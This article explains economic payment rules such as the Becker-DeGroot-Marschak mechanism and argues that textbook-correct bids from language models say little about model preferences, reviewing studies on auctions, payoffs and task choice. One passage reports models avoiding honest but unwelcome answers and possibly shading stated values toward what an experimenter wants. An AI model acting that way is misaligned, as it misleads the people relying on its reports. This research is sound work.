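# Textbook-rational answers from language models in incentive experiments

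## Payment rules that reward truthful answers

In an incentive experiment on a language model (an AI system trained to produce text), a researcher offers the model a choice with payoffs attached and treats its answer as evidence of what the model values or believes. The methods come from experimental economics. Since the 1960s, economists have designed payment rules under which a person who wants money earns the most by answering honestly. They use these rules to measure things they can't observe directly, such as the most a shopper would pay for a jar of honey.

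Language models' training data very probably includes the theory of these payment rules, often alongside the recommended answer. So a model may give the answer that economists recommend without preferring any outcome. To judge such an experiment, a reader needs to know how the rules work, what they assume, and how people behave under them.

### Why economists pay for answers

People tend to overstate what they would pay for something when they don't have to pay it. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) pooled 77 studies that compared stated with actual willingness to pay for consumer goods, and found that the stated amounts were about 21 percent higher on average. Economists call this gap hypothetical bias. Respondents may want to please the interviewer, or may not have thought hard about their household budget.

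A real transaction can still reward untruthful answers. If a seller asks for the most you would pay and then charges you that amount, you have a good reason to name a lower figure. The experimenter needs a rule under which your answer determines whether you trade but not the price. A procedure is incentive compatible if an agent who wants the payoff does best by answering truthfully.

### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism

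The standard example is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, or BDM, which Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964. Suppose a token is worth 6 to a subject. She states a bid, and the experimenter then draws a price at random, with every price between 0 and 10 equally likely. If her bid is at least as high as the price, she buys the token and pays the price, not her bid. Otherwise, she keeps her money and gets no token.

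Her best bid is 6. If she bids 8, the outcome changes only when the price falls between 6 and 8, and then she pays more than 6 for something worth 6 to her. If she bids 4, the outcome changes only when the price falls between 4 and 6, and then she misses a profitable purchase. No false bid leaves her better off at any price, so bidding 6 is a dominant strategy, meaning an action that does at least as well as any other whatever the other players or chance do. This is true however likely each price is and however she feels about risk.

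The expected payoff shows how much a mistake costs. With a bid of b she buys at every price p up to b and gains 6 − p each time. Averaging over the ten units of possible prices gives

(6b − b²/2)/10.

The slope of this expression is (6 − b)/10, which is positive below 6, zero at 6 and negative above it.

| Bid | Chance of buying | Expected payoff | Loss against a bid of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 1.80 |
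| 2 | 20% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 40% | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.75 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.80 | 0 |
| 7 | 70% | 1.75 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 80% | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Bidding a third above or below the true value lowers the expected payoff from 1.8 to 1.6, or by about 11 percent. In general, the expected loss is the square of the error divided by twice the width of the price range. Truthful bidding is therefore optimal, but small errors reduce the payoff very little, and a wider price range makes the loss from any given error smaller.

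Many experiments reverse this procedure. The subject owns a card that she can redeem for a fixed sum, and she names the lowest price she would accept for it. The experimenter then draws an offer, and if it is at least as high as her asking price, she sells the card for the amount offered. By the same reasoning, she should ask for exactly what the card is worth.

### Auctions, beliefs and attitudes to risk

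The second-price auction, also called the Vickrey auction, works on the same principle, with rival bids in place of the random draw. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid again determines whether she buys but not what she pays, so bidding her value is a dominant strategy.

The corresponding tool for beliefs is a proper scoring rule, a formula that pays people for reporting a probability and makes their expected payment highest when they report what they actually believe. For instance, the quadratic rule starts with a fixed prize and subtracts the squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Someone who thinks rain is 70 percent likely gets the highest expected payment by reporting 0.7.

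"Expected score" relies on expected utility theory, which BDM with a token of known worth does not need. The theory describes an agent who assigns a utility u(x) to each outcome x, weights the utilities by their probabilities and picks the option with the highest sum. It puts very little restriction on the shape of u. An agent whose utility is simply the amount of money is risk neutral and values a coin flip between 100 and nothing at 50. An agent whose utility is the square root of the amount gets an expected utility of 5 from the same flip, which is the utility of 25 for sure. Her certainty equivalent, the sure amount she values as much as the gamble, is therefore 25. Both agents obey the theory, which does not by itself prescribe risk neutrality, so a subject who answers "50" is not more rational than one who answers "25".

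A risk-averse person facing the quadratic rule with money prizes has a reason to shade her report toward one half, because a truthful report maximizes her expected money and she would give up some of that to reduce her risk. When the object for sale in a BDM task is itself a gamble, preferring more money to less is not enough to make a truthful answer optimal. Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, review work from the 1980s on this point. The random price turns the task into a gamble over gambles, so a truthful answer is optimal only if the subject's ranking of two options stays the same when the experimenter mixes both with the same third option. Economists call this condition the independence axiom, and real people's choices often violate it.

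### Induced and home-grown values

The token's value of 6 is an induced value, meaning that the experimenter assigns it. A home-grown value is one that subjects bring to the experiment and the experimenter does not know, such as their liking for a particular wine.

Vernon Smith's theory of induced value, as set out in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (Smith, 1980), rests on a single precept. A subject who can choose freely between two alternatives that differ only in how much of the reward they yield will always take the one that yields more. If that holds, the experimenter can create demand for a meaningless commodity by promising the subject certain sums for units of it. The shape of her utility for money doesn't matter, provided that she prefers more to less. Smith answers the complaint that this is artificial by pointing out that shares and banknotes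 also get value from the claims they give the holder.

The advantage of induced values over home-grown ones is that the experimenter can check whether an answer is right. If the card is worth $3 and the subject asks for $4, she has made a mistake or wants something other than the money.

Real money also affects bids differently for induced and home-grown values. Jacquemet, Joule and colleagues (2011), in *Do people always pay less than they say?*, ran the same second-price auction with both. In the induced-value part, 108 students in Paris and Lyon bid in groups of nine for a good that each could resell to the experimenter at a private price between 24 and 84 units. Some kept their profits, while the rest received only a flat fee. The two groups' bids showed no hypothetical bias. In the home-grown part, 36 students bid for the right to "adopt" a dolphin through a wildlife charity, and those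 who bid hypothetically offered substantially more than those who would have to pay. This part had only 18 people per condition, but Jacquemet and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Murphy, Stevens and Yadav that used BDM for a private good and likewise found hypothetical bias with home-grown values but not with induced ones.

Plausibly, a subject with an induced value only has to work out the payment rule, while a subject with a home-grown value also has to work out what she wants, and real money changes how she does that. If so, induced-value tasks mostly test comprehension, which makes it hard to learn from them whether a subject cares about the payoff.

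### How people bid in BDM

Most people do not give the right answer. Drichoutis and colleagues tested 2,575 online participants on the selling version of BDM, using cards worth $1 or $3 and random offers from zero to a maximum of $4, $5 or $6. Participants first saw worked examples and answered comprehension questions. After the researchers excluded inattentive participants, only 15.5 percent of the asking prices equaled the card's value, and fewer than a third came within 10 percent of it. The average error was about half the card's value.

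Raising the chance of payment did not make answers more accurate. Some participants were certain to receive what they earned, others had a 50, 1 or 0.2 percent chance, and one group knew the exercise was hypothetical. The average error was 51 percent of the card's value when payment was certain and 55 percent when it was hypothetical, a difference that was not statistically significant. The flat top of the payoff curve probably explains some of this. If all offers up to $6 are equally likely, asking $1.50 for a $1 card costs about two cents in expectation, which is too little to make most people rethink their answer.

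The range of possible prices did affect the answers, although in theory it should not. Bohm, in *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice*, had already reported that the upper limit of the price draw influences the selling prices people state. Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis (2026), in *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan*, describe a case in which the card's value stayed at $3 and only the top of the range was raised. When the top went from $4 to $6, the average asking price rose by $0.74 to $3.41, and it reached $5.45 under a wider range.

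One well-known explanation is that people think they are playing a different game. Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, gave subjects a card with a known value and asked for a selling price. The card was worth $2, and without training about one subject in six named a price within five cents of that. Cason and Plott concluded that a good share of the others had mistaken BDM for a first-price auction, in which a seller receives the price she names. Under that rule, asking for more than the card is worth makes sense. With a $3 card and offers up to $6, such a seller expects to gain (a − 3)(6 − a)/6 from an asking price a, so her best choice is $4.50. If offers only go up to $4, her best choice is $3.50. This misunderstanding would therefore produce both the high asking prices and their rise with the range. Cason and Plott also warned more broadly that researchers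 can mistake errors for unusual preferences.

It is less certain that first-price confusion causes the mistaken answers than that the mistakes occur. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated the result but found that the same misconception could not also explain people's choices in closely related tasks. Drichoutis and Nayga (2019), in *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load*, made the task more mentally demanding, expecting more subjects to mistake it for the simpler game, but found no evidence of the first-price confusion. The data from Drichoutis and colleagues, which Horlick and colleagues reuse, are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. When offers stopped at $4, the average asking price for a $3 card was $2.70, yet a seller who believes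 she will receive her own price has no reason to ask for less than the card is worth. Horlick and colleagues suspect that people drift toward the middle of whatever scale they see, which would fit a low average on a short range and a high one on a long range.

Mamadehussene and Sguera (2023) give a more charitable account in *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism*. They argue that people have to make an effort to learn their own preferences and that the range of prices changes how much effort is worthwhile. Answers can then vary with the range even though the mechanism remains incentive compatible. This seems reasonable for a home-grown value but is harder to apply to a card with "$3" printed on it, where there is not much to learn.

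### What the guarantee assumes

The mathematical derivation for BDM is undisputed, but it applies to a subject only under three assumptions, which an experimenter has to establish separately.

Smith's precept is that the subject has to want the payoff, but he added several qualifications. A subject may dislike the work of thinking and calculating more than she likes the reward. She may also care about what other participants get, or enjoy making certain choices for their own sake. Experimenters who pay human subjects in cash can usually assume that the money outweighs these other motives. They can't assume this with a language model, and the experiment is partly meant to find out whether anything functions as a reward for the model during a conversation.

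The subject also has to believe that the experimenter will pay. Smith compares a subject who has no right to redeem her units to an investor offered shares with no claim on the company's earnings or assets. Neither has a reason to buy. A model told that "this token is worth 6 to you" usually has no such right, since it cannot redeem the token for anything. In Smith's terms, it is closer to a subject told to act as if profits were real. He thought such role-playing could be informative, but that the results were more likely to vary with the experimenter, the subject group and the complexity of the task. He also allowed that play money can work as an incentive for subjects who enjoy winning it, as long as they prefer more of it to less. A stable preference for more points would therefore be enough for the theory, but an experimenter cannot assume that a model has such a preference.

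Finally, the subject has to understand the rule. Of the three assumptions, this one fails most visibly among humans, as the record on BDM shows. Failures of the other two can be much harder to see. The participants whom Drichoutis and colleagues paid nothing did about as well as those who were certain to be paid, so nobody could have told from the asking prices alone who had a real incentive.

### Textbook-rational answering

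Most mechanisms and standard problems have a textbook answer, the response that standard theory prescribes. In the BDM example, it is a bid of 6. Textbook-rational answering means giving the textbook answer because of knowledge of the theory rather than a desire for the payoff.

A model that gives the correct answer, a bid of 6, could have reached it in three ways. It may recall a known result, recognizing BDM and repeating the advice to bid one's value. It may calculate the optimum as an exercise, as a student finds the profit-maximizing output of an imaginary factory with no stake in the profit. Or it may act on a preference, bidding 6 because that bid best serves something it favours. Textbook-rational answering covers recall and calculation, but not preference.

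There are good reasons to expect the first two from current models. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and experimental economics is well represented in the kind of writing these collections contain. For example, *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior* (Holt, 2005) is a draft textbook, available on the open web, that matches its chapters with classroom experiments and prints the instructions in appendices. Whether any particular model saw that book is unknown, but this hardly matters because the same material appears in countless lecture notes and journal articles. Those articles tend to state the dominant strategy alongside the rule. Even the instructions can include the answer, since Bohm notes that experimenters have been so sure of BDM that they often tell subjects that reporting their true price is in their interest.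 A model trained to continue text like this is therefore likely to continue a description of BDM with a truthful bid.

Later stages of training encourage the same behavior. Developers reward models for correctly solving problems with checkable answers, many of them in mathematics, and a BDM task with a stated value and price range looks like one of these problems. Developers also train models to follow instructions and accept the premises of a question. If a model trained this way is told that a token is worth 6 to it, it will normally accept that value and look for the best bid, as it would if the question were about a buyer called Alice.

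This is an inference from how developers build these systems, and it does not show that any given answer came from recall or calculation. But it does make exact answers less surprising from a model than from a person. People bid the exact value in about one BDM task out of six, even after instruction. If a model bids exactly 6 every time, the obvious first guess is that it knows the theory or can derive it. Some wrong answers could also come from knowing the published literature, which describes how people misbid. A model playing an ordinary participant could ask too much for its card without having misunderstood anything.

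## Why a truthful-looking answer does not show a preference

A correct bid in a BDM task is weak evidence that a language model has a preference, because a model with no interest in the payoff would very probably make the same bid. Economists who run the task on people assume from the start that bidders want the payoff, and use that assumption to infer each bidder's value from the bid. Researchers who run it on a language model often hope to reason in the opposite direction, from a correct bid to the existence of a preference.

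### Three explanations and one bid

A model would bid 6 for the token worth 6 whether it recalled the textbook answer, calculated the best bid or acted on a preference. Asking the model to explain its bid doesn't help much to distinguish these cases, since a model acting on a preference could give the same textbook argument as a model reciting it from memory.

The explanations can also overlap. A model that wanted the token would probably still use what it knows about BDM to choose its bid, as an economist would when bidding for a bottle of wine. Knowledge of the theory therefore doesn't rule out a preference. But a preference helps explain the answer only if the model would have answered differently had it been indifferent to the token.

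Economists who use language models to simulate human subjects have worried that the models may only be repeating memorized solutions. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) compares a model to a student preparing for a game theory exam. A student who has only memorized solutions fails when the payoffs or available actions change, while a good student can handle the new game, and the paper argues that models often resemble the good student. It adds that a model that behaves as economic theory predicts may even be desirable in a simulation, provided the theory is correct. The difference between the two students doesn't help someone looking for a preference, because a student in an exam can calculate or recall the right answer without having a stake in the game.

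A truthful bid should barely change anyone's estimate of whether a model wants the payoff or merely recalls the theory. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model that wants the payoff bids truthfully with probability 0.95, and one that merely recalls the theory does so with probability 0.98. The first number is slightly lower because a model can want the payoff and still misread the rule. By Bayes' rule, a truthful bid multiplies the odds of preference against recall by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. An experimenter who started at even odds would then give preference a probability of 49.2 percent, and one who started at 20 percent would give it 19.5 percent.

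Running more trials doesn't solve this. With the same numbers, a hundred truthful bids in a row would make the odds 22 to 1 against preference, but swapping the two guesses would make them 22 to 1 in favor. The conclusion would depend entirely on a gap of three percentage points that nobody has measured, and on treating repeated answers from one model as independent, which they usually aren't.

A false bid would shift the odds more than a truthful one. Under the original guesses, a false bid has probability 0.05 if the model has a preference and 0.02 if it recalls the answer, so it favors preference by 2.5 to 1. But this advantage would disappear if a model that recalls the theory sometimes imitated a confused human participant, so mistakes are not good evidence of a preference.

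An observation is informative when the competing explanations give it very different probabilities. If a response had an 80 percent chance when the model has a preference and a 10 percent chance when it is recalling a textbook, seeing that response once would turn even odds into 8 to 1 in favor of preference. The ordinary BDM task offers no such response, because both explanations predict the truthful bid, which is optimal under the mechanism and recommended by textbooks.

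### Where the number comes from

When the experimenter assigns the model a value in the prompt, the correct bid depends only on the theory and the prompt, not on what the model favors. In theory, the bid should equal the value, so a model assigned a value of 6 should bid 6, and if the experimenter changes the value to 7, it should bid 7. A perfect match between assigned values and bids over a hundred trials would show only that the model reads the prompt and knows or can derive the rule.

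A home-grown value looks more promising as evidence of a preference, but it could come from at least two other sources. If an experimenter offers a jar of honey without saying what it is worth, the best strategy in theory is still to report one's value, but the theory doesn't supply a number. The model has probably read the prices of many jars of honey, so it can name a typical one. It can also take on the role of a particular sort of buyer and estimate what that buyer would pay.

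Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, show how far such numbers can move. They built 480 descriptions of hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor, minibar, cancellation terms, use of a guest smartphone and access to the hotel's club. They paired these into 240 choices and told each model that it was an assistant who had to decide for a user. The models never named a price. Reusens and colleagues inferred one by fitting a multinomial logit model, in which each room has a utility U equal to a weighted sum of its attributes and the probability of choosing room A over room B is

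e^U(A) / (e^U(A) + e^U(B)).

If one attribute adds as much utility as a price cut of HK$300, the implied willingness to pay for it is HK$300.

With no information about the user, the fitted weights made economic sense for the three larger models that Reusens and colleagues report. Desirable features counted in favor of a room and a higher price counted against it. The implied value of each feature differed a good deal between models. Reusens and colleagues compared these values with an earlier survey by Masiero and colleagues, in which hotel guests valued club access at HK$437 a night and a harbor view at HK$771. All three models valued club access much more than the guests did, and a harbor view less.

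Adding two sentences about the user changed the results greatly. In one version, the user was on a business trip, and the company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. In another, the user was a student traveling as cheaply as possible.

| Implied value of club access (HK$ per night) | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
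| Business traveler | 9,746 | 12,730 | 92,562 |
| Student | −190 | 160 | no estimate: always chose the cheaper room |

Among the human guests, business travelers valued club access at HK$513, about a quarter more than the HK$411 for leisure travelers. The largest figures in the table shouldn't be taken literally. Room prices ran from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200, so two rooms never differed in price by more than HK$1,600. An estimate of HK$92,562 mostly means that price had almost no effect on the model's choices.

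Smaller changes to the prompt also affected the implied values. The original prompt explained that club access included breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When Reusens and colleagues cut that explanation, the implied value of club access fell by nearly half for all three models. A longer, more flattering description of the harbor view nearly doubled the view's implied value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two.

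The models were choosing for someone else, so an assistant that spends more when the company is paying is arguably doing its job rather than failing. Choosing for someone else also makes it hard to read the baseline figures as the models' own values. When the prompt doesn't describe the user, the figures may come from a guess about a typical hotel guest. Gemini's values were fairly stable when Reusens and colleagues paraphrased the prompt, but a model can give roughly the same number each time without that number reflecting its own values.

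An earlier paper, *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), reports similar evidence from four models given personas defined by gender, age, education, ethnicity or occupation. One set of tasks measured how consistently a model divided 100 points between two accounts as the exchange rates changed. Personas did not significantly alter this consistency in any of 112 tests. In other tasks, which included dividing money with a stranger and taking a gamble, personas significantly changed the choices in 35.7 percent of 280 tests. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that a model has a general ability to choose consistently while the prompt determines much of what it chooses.

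### If the model states its value anyway

A defender of BDM can accept all of this and still argue that the bid reveals a value. If a model recites "bid your value" and then follows that advice by bidding 4 for the honey, it must have had a value to bid. Human economists also know the theory, and nobody throws out their bids for that reason.

The answer of 4 may carry information, as the objection says, but that information comes from the model's willingness to name a number, which a plain question would also have revealed. BDM is useful in human experiments because people who misreport their value risk a worse outcome for themselves. A model that doesn't want the honey or the money has nothing to lose by misreporting, so the mechanism gives it no new reason to be accurate. Its bid is then as credible as its answer to "What is the most you would pay for this?"

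Wang, Yao and colleagues note that researchers can't pay models real money and that models may lack any utility function of their own, so they are less likely than people to misreport strategically. They still recommend describing the usual payment scheme, to keep experiments on models comparable with those on people. That is a sensible reason to include it, but it doesn't make the resulting answers better evidence than unincentivized ones. In their consistency tasks, they found that removing the hypothetical payment made no substantial difference.

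An experimenter can check whether the mechanism contributes anything by comparing BDM answers with unincentivized ones. The comparison needs the same goods, separate conversations and preferably three versions of the task:

- a plain question about the most the model would pay
- the full BDM instructions, with a consequence that the experimenter actually carries out
- the same BDM instructions, with a statement that nothing will follow from the answer.

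If the plain question and the full version produce the same answers, the experiment has detected no effect of the mechanism, and the experimenter should report the results as stated values. If the answers differ, the cause may be the payoff or the wording, since a page about random prices could lead a model to draw on published bids. The third version, which says that nothing will follow from the answer, helps to separate these explanations. If its answers match those from the full version, the change came from the instructions rather than the payoff. If they differ, the payoff may have had an effect, but the model might also be treating the statement that nothing will follow as a cue about how to answer.

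The goods should have home-grown values. With an induced value, even people who know that they won't be paid bid much like those who will, so agreement between the versions would mean little. With home-grown values, people's stated amounts exceed their actual ones by about 21 percent on average, which gives the experimenter a gap to look for. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference d between two versions at the usual 5 percent significance level, when answers have standard deviation s, each version needs roughly

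n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)²

answers. If s is half the average bid and d is 21 percent of it, n is about 90. These should come from different goods and wordings, because asking a model the same question 90 times yields far less than 90 independent answers. An experimenter who wants to claim that the versions agree also has to say in advance how small a difference counts as agreement. Failing to find a significant difference in a small sample is not enough.

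### Following the theory as a preference

Someone might object that if a model gives the theoretically correct answer every time, across wordings and values, it has a stable disposition to choose one response over others. Many economists and some philosophers mean nothing more than that by "preference". On this view, consistent textbook-rational answering is a preference, so it can't be an alternative explanation to preference.

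Even if a stable disposition to follow theory counts as a preference, it is a preference for a certain way of answering, whereas the experiment was supposed to measure how the model ranks the token, the honey or the hotel room. A model disposed to answer correctly will bid 6 for anything that is assigned a value of 6 in the prompt, including things it would turn down if asked about them directly. Its bids therefore can't show which of these things it favors.

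GPT-4o's behavior in experiments by Wang, Yao and colleagues shows why it matters what a model is disposed to seek. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. As the responder, GPT-4o was willing to accept $1 out of $100 in all 100 runs. A textbook player who wants only money does much the same, since a dollar is better than nothing. In the dictator game, where one player decides on the division, such a player keeps everything, but GPT-4o consistently gave away half. That makes it hard to explain its answer in the ultimatum game by a desire for money, even though that answer alone suggests one. An unusually generous player who never resents a bad offer could give both answers, and so could a model that gives a well-known answer to each well-known game.

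If a model prefers the token, it should also choose the token over alternatives in tasks that look nothing like BDM, and perhaps take some action to get it.

### Whether payoffs matter to models

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, tested whether promising money affects the accuracy of 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and decoding letters. One version of the prompt promised a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer, and another said there was no payment. Each model did each task 20 times per version, for a total of 3,680 answers per version. Accuracy was 68.6 percent with the promised bonus and 68.1 percent without it. Telling the models that they were human participants made no difference either.

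The result is clear but has several possible explanations. The models may not care about money. They may also have treated the promise as empty, which would be reasonable, since they have no way to receive or spend fifty cents. Belotti and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that a model always exerts the maximum effort its architecture allows and so has nothing extra to offer. That seems too strong for models that write out their reasoning before answering, because they do more computation when they write more.

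The wording of a payoff can also change a model's behavior when the payoff itself stays the same. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), five models played games with the payoffs multiplied by different factors. The scaling changed only the units and had no consequence for anyone, but it shifted cooperation by as much as 0.636, in Grok. The models often moved in opposite directions, and much of the change came from factors at or below 1. In human experiments, even large increases in real stakes usually have modest effects. So a model whose answers change with the size of the payoff may be responding to the numerals.

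*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the general principles that models endorse with their decisions in specific scenarios, which it calls revealed preferences. For instance, it asked models whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then whether an autonomous car should swerve into one pedestrian to spare five others. GPT-4.1's probability of favoring a given principle differed by an average of 0.37 between the general question and the scenarios. This is useful evidence about sensitivity to context, but the car is imaginary, so the answer about it has no more consequences than the answer about the general principle.

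Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *AI Revealed Preferences* and try to address it. They gave 20 models from ten providers a series of choices between two tasks and required each model to start on the task it had chosen. They call this design incentive compatible, with the task itself as the stake instead of money. They define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

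One experiment offered models a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as sorting 20 or 40 words alphabetically. Half of the job types were tedious and half were creative, like writing metaphors. At the same output length, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, and more capable models showed a larger gap. In a second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Some questions came from Quora. Others, which the researchers call leisure, were written to elicit the sort of text that models produce when told to write whatever they like. Nearly every model favored the leisure questions. A model would typically pick its favorite category over its least favorite 97 percent of the time. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. A model that avoids unwelcome truths might also adjust a stated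 value toward what the experimenter seems to want, so models may have more reason to misreport than is assumed.

These choices are better evidence than a truthful bid in BDM. Textbooks don't cover whether to sort 20 words or 40, so a model can't find the answer by recalling economic theory, and it also gets what it picks. But incentive compatibility guarantees honest choices only from an agent who wants the payoff, which here is getting to do one task instead of another. If a model doesn't care which task it does, its choice must come from something else. For example, many people in human writing prefer not to alphabetize lists, and a model could reproduce their choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues argue that many of the preferences are not easily explained by training objectives, but they had no access to models from before the later stages of training, so they couldn't test where the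 preferences came from.

Two further details matter to anyone copying the design. Several models strongly tended to pick the option in a particular position, either first or second. The researchers corrected their preference scores for this, but it may still have inflated the apparent link between capability and consistency in the third experiment, on occupational tasks. In that experiment they also cut off each model's work after 300 tokens (words or parts of words) without telling the model. This may be harmless for now, because the choice only requires the model to expect to do the job. But experimental economists avoid deceiving subjects partly because later subjects hear about it, and later models may learn about the cutoff if the paper is in their training data.

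All three experiments required the models to act on their choices, so the results can't show whether that requirement changed anything. Testing this would need a version in which models face the same choices but don't have to act on them.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether a model's stated preferences can motivate it. They first had seven models choose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving a number of people from a named country or enacting a particular policy. From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, where a larger gap between two utilities meant the model was more likely to choose the outcome with the higher one. On the 5 percent of pairs set aside for testing, these utilities predicted the models' choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944.

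The models had coherent preferences by the usual standards, but some of that coherence is easy to achieve. Three of the four groups of outcomes involved numbers of people or animals saved, and the fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number. To get those comparisons right, a model needs little more than the rule that saving more is better. That rule can't account for all of the coherence, because accuracy was 0.921 for political policies, which had no such count.

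Next, Zhou and Ackerman offered the outcomes as rewards. They asked each model for an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical incident or a translation from Chinese, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The two prompts in each comparison differed only in the outcome they named, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged which piece of work was better without seeing the promised reward.

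If the preferences had worked as incentives, the better reward should have produced better work. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties. In the rest, work done for the better reward won 51.2 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), about what chance would produce. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the better reward.

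A null result like this could mean that the judges couldn't detect differences or that the models couldn't write any better. Zhou and Ackerman ran the same procedure with other changes to the prompt to find out:

| Change to the prompt | Share of decided comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome as the reward, against a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to make a strong effort, against no such request | 76.8% |
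| Calling the model "world-class" at the task, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome as the reward, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The judges could tell that the models wrote better when told to. This also counts against Belotti and colleagues' suggestion that models always do their best, at least for work that varies in quality rather than being right or wrong. Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that a larger gap in utility helped. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

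Models did write worse when success would fund something harmful that their developers had probably trained them to oppose, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. A learned reluctance to help with harmful requests would explain this without any general tendency to work toward favored outcomes, but it would still be too sweeping to say that payoffs never affect what models do. Zhou and Ackerman also note that they didn't test the latest frontier models because of the cost.

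The results of these two studies are compatible, because a model may really be disposed to choose an option and still have little motivation to work for it. In the task-choice experiments, a model gets the option it favors by naming it, but in the writing competition it would have to do better work to get it. Zhou and Ackerman describe a similar result in an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, where models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

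A BDM bid falls between the two. It takes no effort, but it commits the bidder to paying a price, and the mechanism only works if she would rather not pay. An experimenter therefore needs a price that the model would rather avoid. Promised dollars are a poor candidate, but tedious work might be a better one. If a model reliably avoids sorting long lists, the experimenter could set the price as a number of words to sort and then hold the model to the trade. Neither study tried this, and an experimenter would first have to show that the model still avoids the work when offered something in return.

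## How closely current models follow the textbook answer

The first step in judging an incentive experiment on a language model is to measure how closely the model follows theory in a transparent version of the task, which presents the incentives in a form an economist would recognize at once. If the model gives the textbook answer nearly every time on that version, its truthful answer in the experiment was predictable, whether it came from recall, calculation or preference. If it doesn't, the experimenter has to find out why before interpreting its answers.

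The evidence so far is mixed. Some recent models bid in simple auctions almost exactly as theory prescribes, while older models' bids are off by several dollars. But recent models depart from theory in at least one well-known game.

### Tests of economic knowledge

Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) built *STEER*, an early and very broad test. They listed 64 "elements of rationality", each with a well-defined right answer. These range from basic ones, such as ranking options consistently, to ones that require game theory, such as finding a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. For 49 of the elements, they had GPT-4 Turbo write 24,500 multiple-choice questions in total and checked a tenth of them by hand. They graded the difficulty from 1 to 13 and tested 14 models.

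GPT-4 Turbo did best, with excellent results up to grade 5 and decent results up to grade 7. From grade 9, where it had to choose the best response to another player's action, it did no better than guessing. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did not reliably do better than guessing.

These scores are out of date, because later models solve much harder strategic problems. This kind of test is still useful as a warning, since a model that does well on it probably knows the textbook answer to a standard incentive task. But the test can't show what the model will do when it has to make a bid or a move.

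Raman and colleagues also mapped which elements depend on simpler ones. Eliminating bad strategies over several rounds, for instance, requires finding the best response to a fixed action. They point out that a model that passes the harder test but fails the simpler one might do worse if the harder problem were presented differently. Passing only the harder test would suggest recall rather than calculation, and experimenters can check for this by asking a few questions about the steps behind the textbook answer.

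### Bidding in sealed auctions

Auctions provide more direct evidence because the model has to act. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, last revised September 2026), Shah, Zhu and colleagues ran auctions among three copies of the same model. In the simplest version, each bidder had a private value for the item, drawn at random between $0 and $49.

In a second-price auction, the textbook answer is to bid one's value. In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so bidding her value would leave her no profit. Suppose a bidder with value v bids b against two rivals who each bid two thirds of their values. Her chance of beating both is proportional to b², so her expected profit is proportional to (v − b)b². The slope is 2vb − 3b², which is zero when b = 2v/3. Bidding two thirds of one's value is therefore the best reply to rivals who do the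 same, which makes it the equilibrium for risk-neutral bidders.

Shah and colleagues measured how far bids were from the theoretical bid on average, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. They reconstructed the human figures for comparison from published summary statistics, so the human column is approximate.

| Auction | People | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama-3-8B |
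|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, private values | 5.6% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.0% | 54.9% |
| First-price, private values | 24.8% | 0.1% | 27.6% | 24.1% | 27.1% | 38.2% |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2% | 14.8% | 40.6% | 27.2% | 30.9% | 32.3% |
| First-price, common value | 47.6% | 30.2% | 60.0% | 54.1% | 59.5% | 53.7% |

GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five that reasons at length before answering, followed theory almost perfectly when values were private. In the second-price auction, only one of its 87 bids was more than 2 percent away from the bidder's value.

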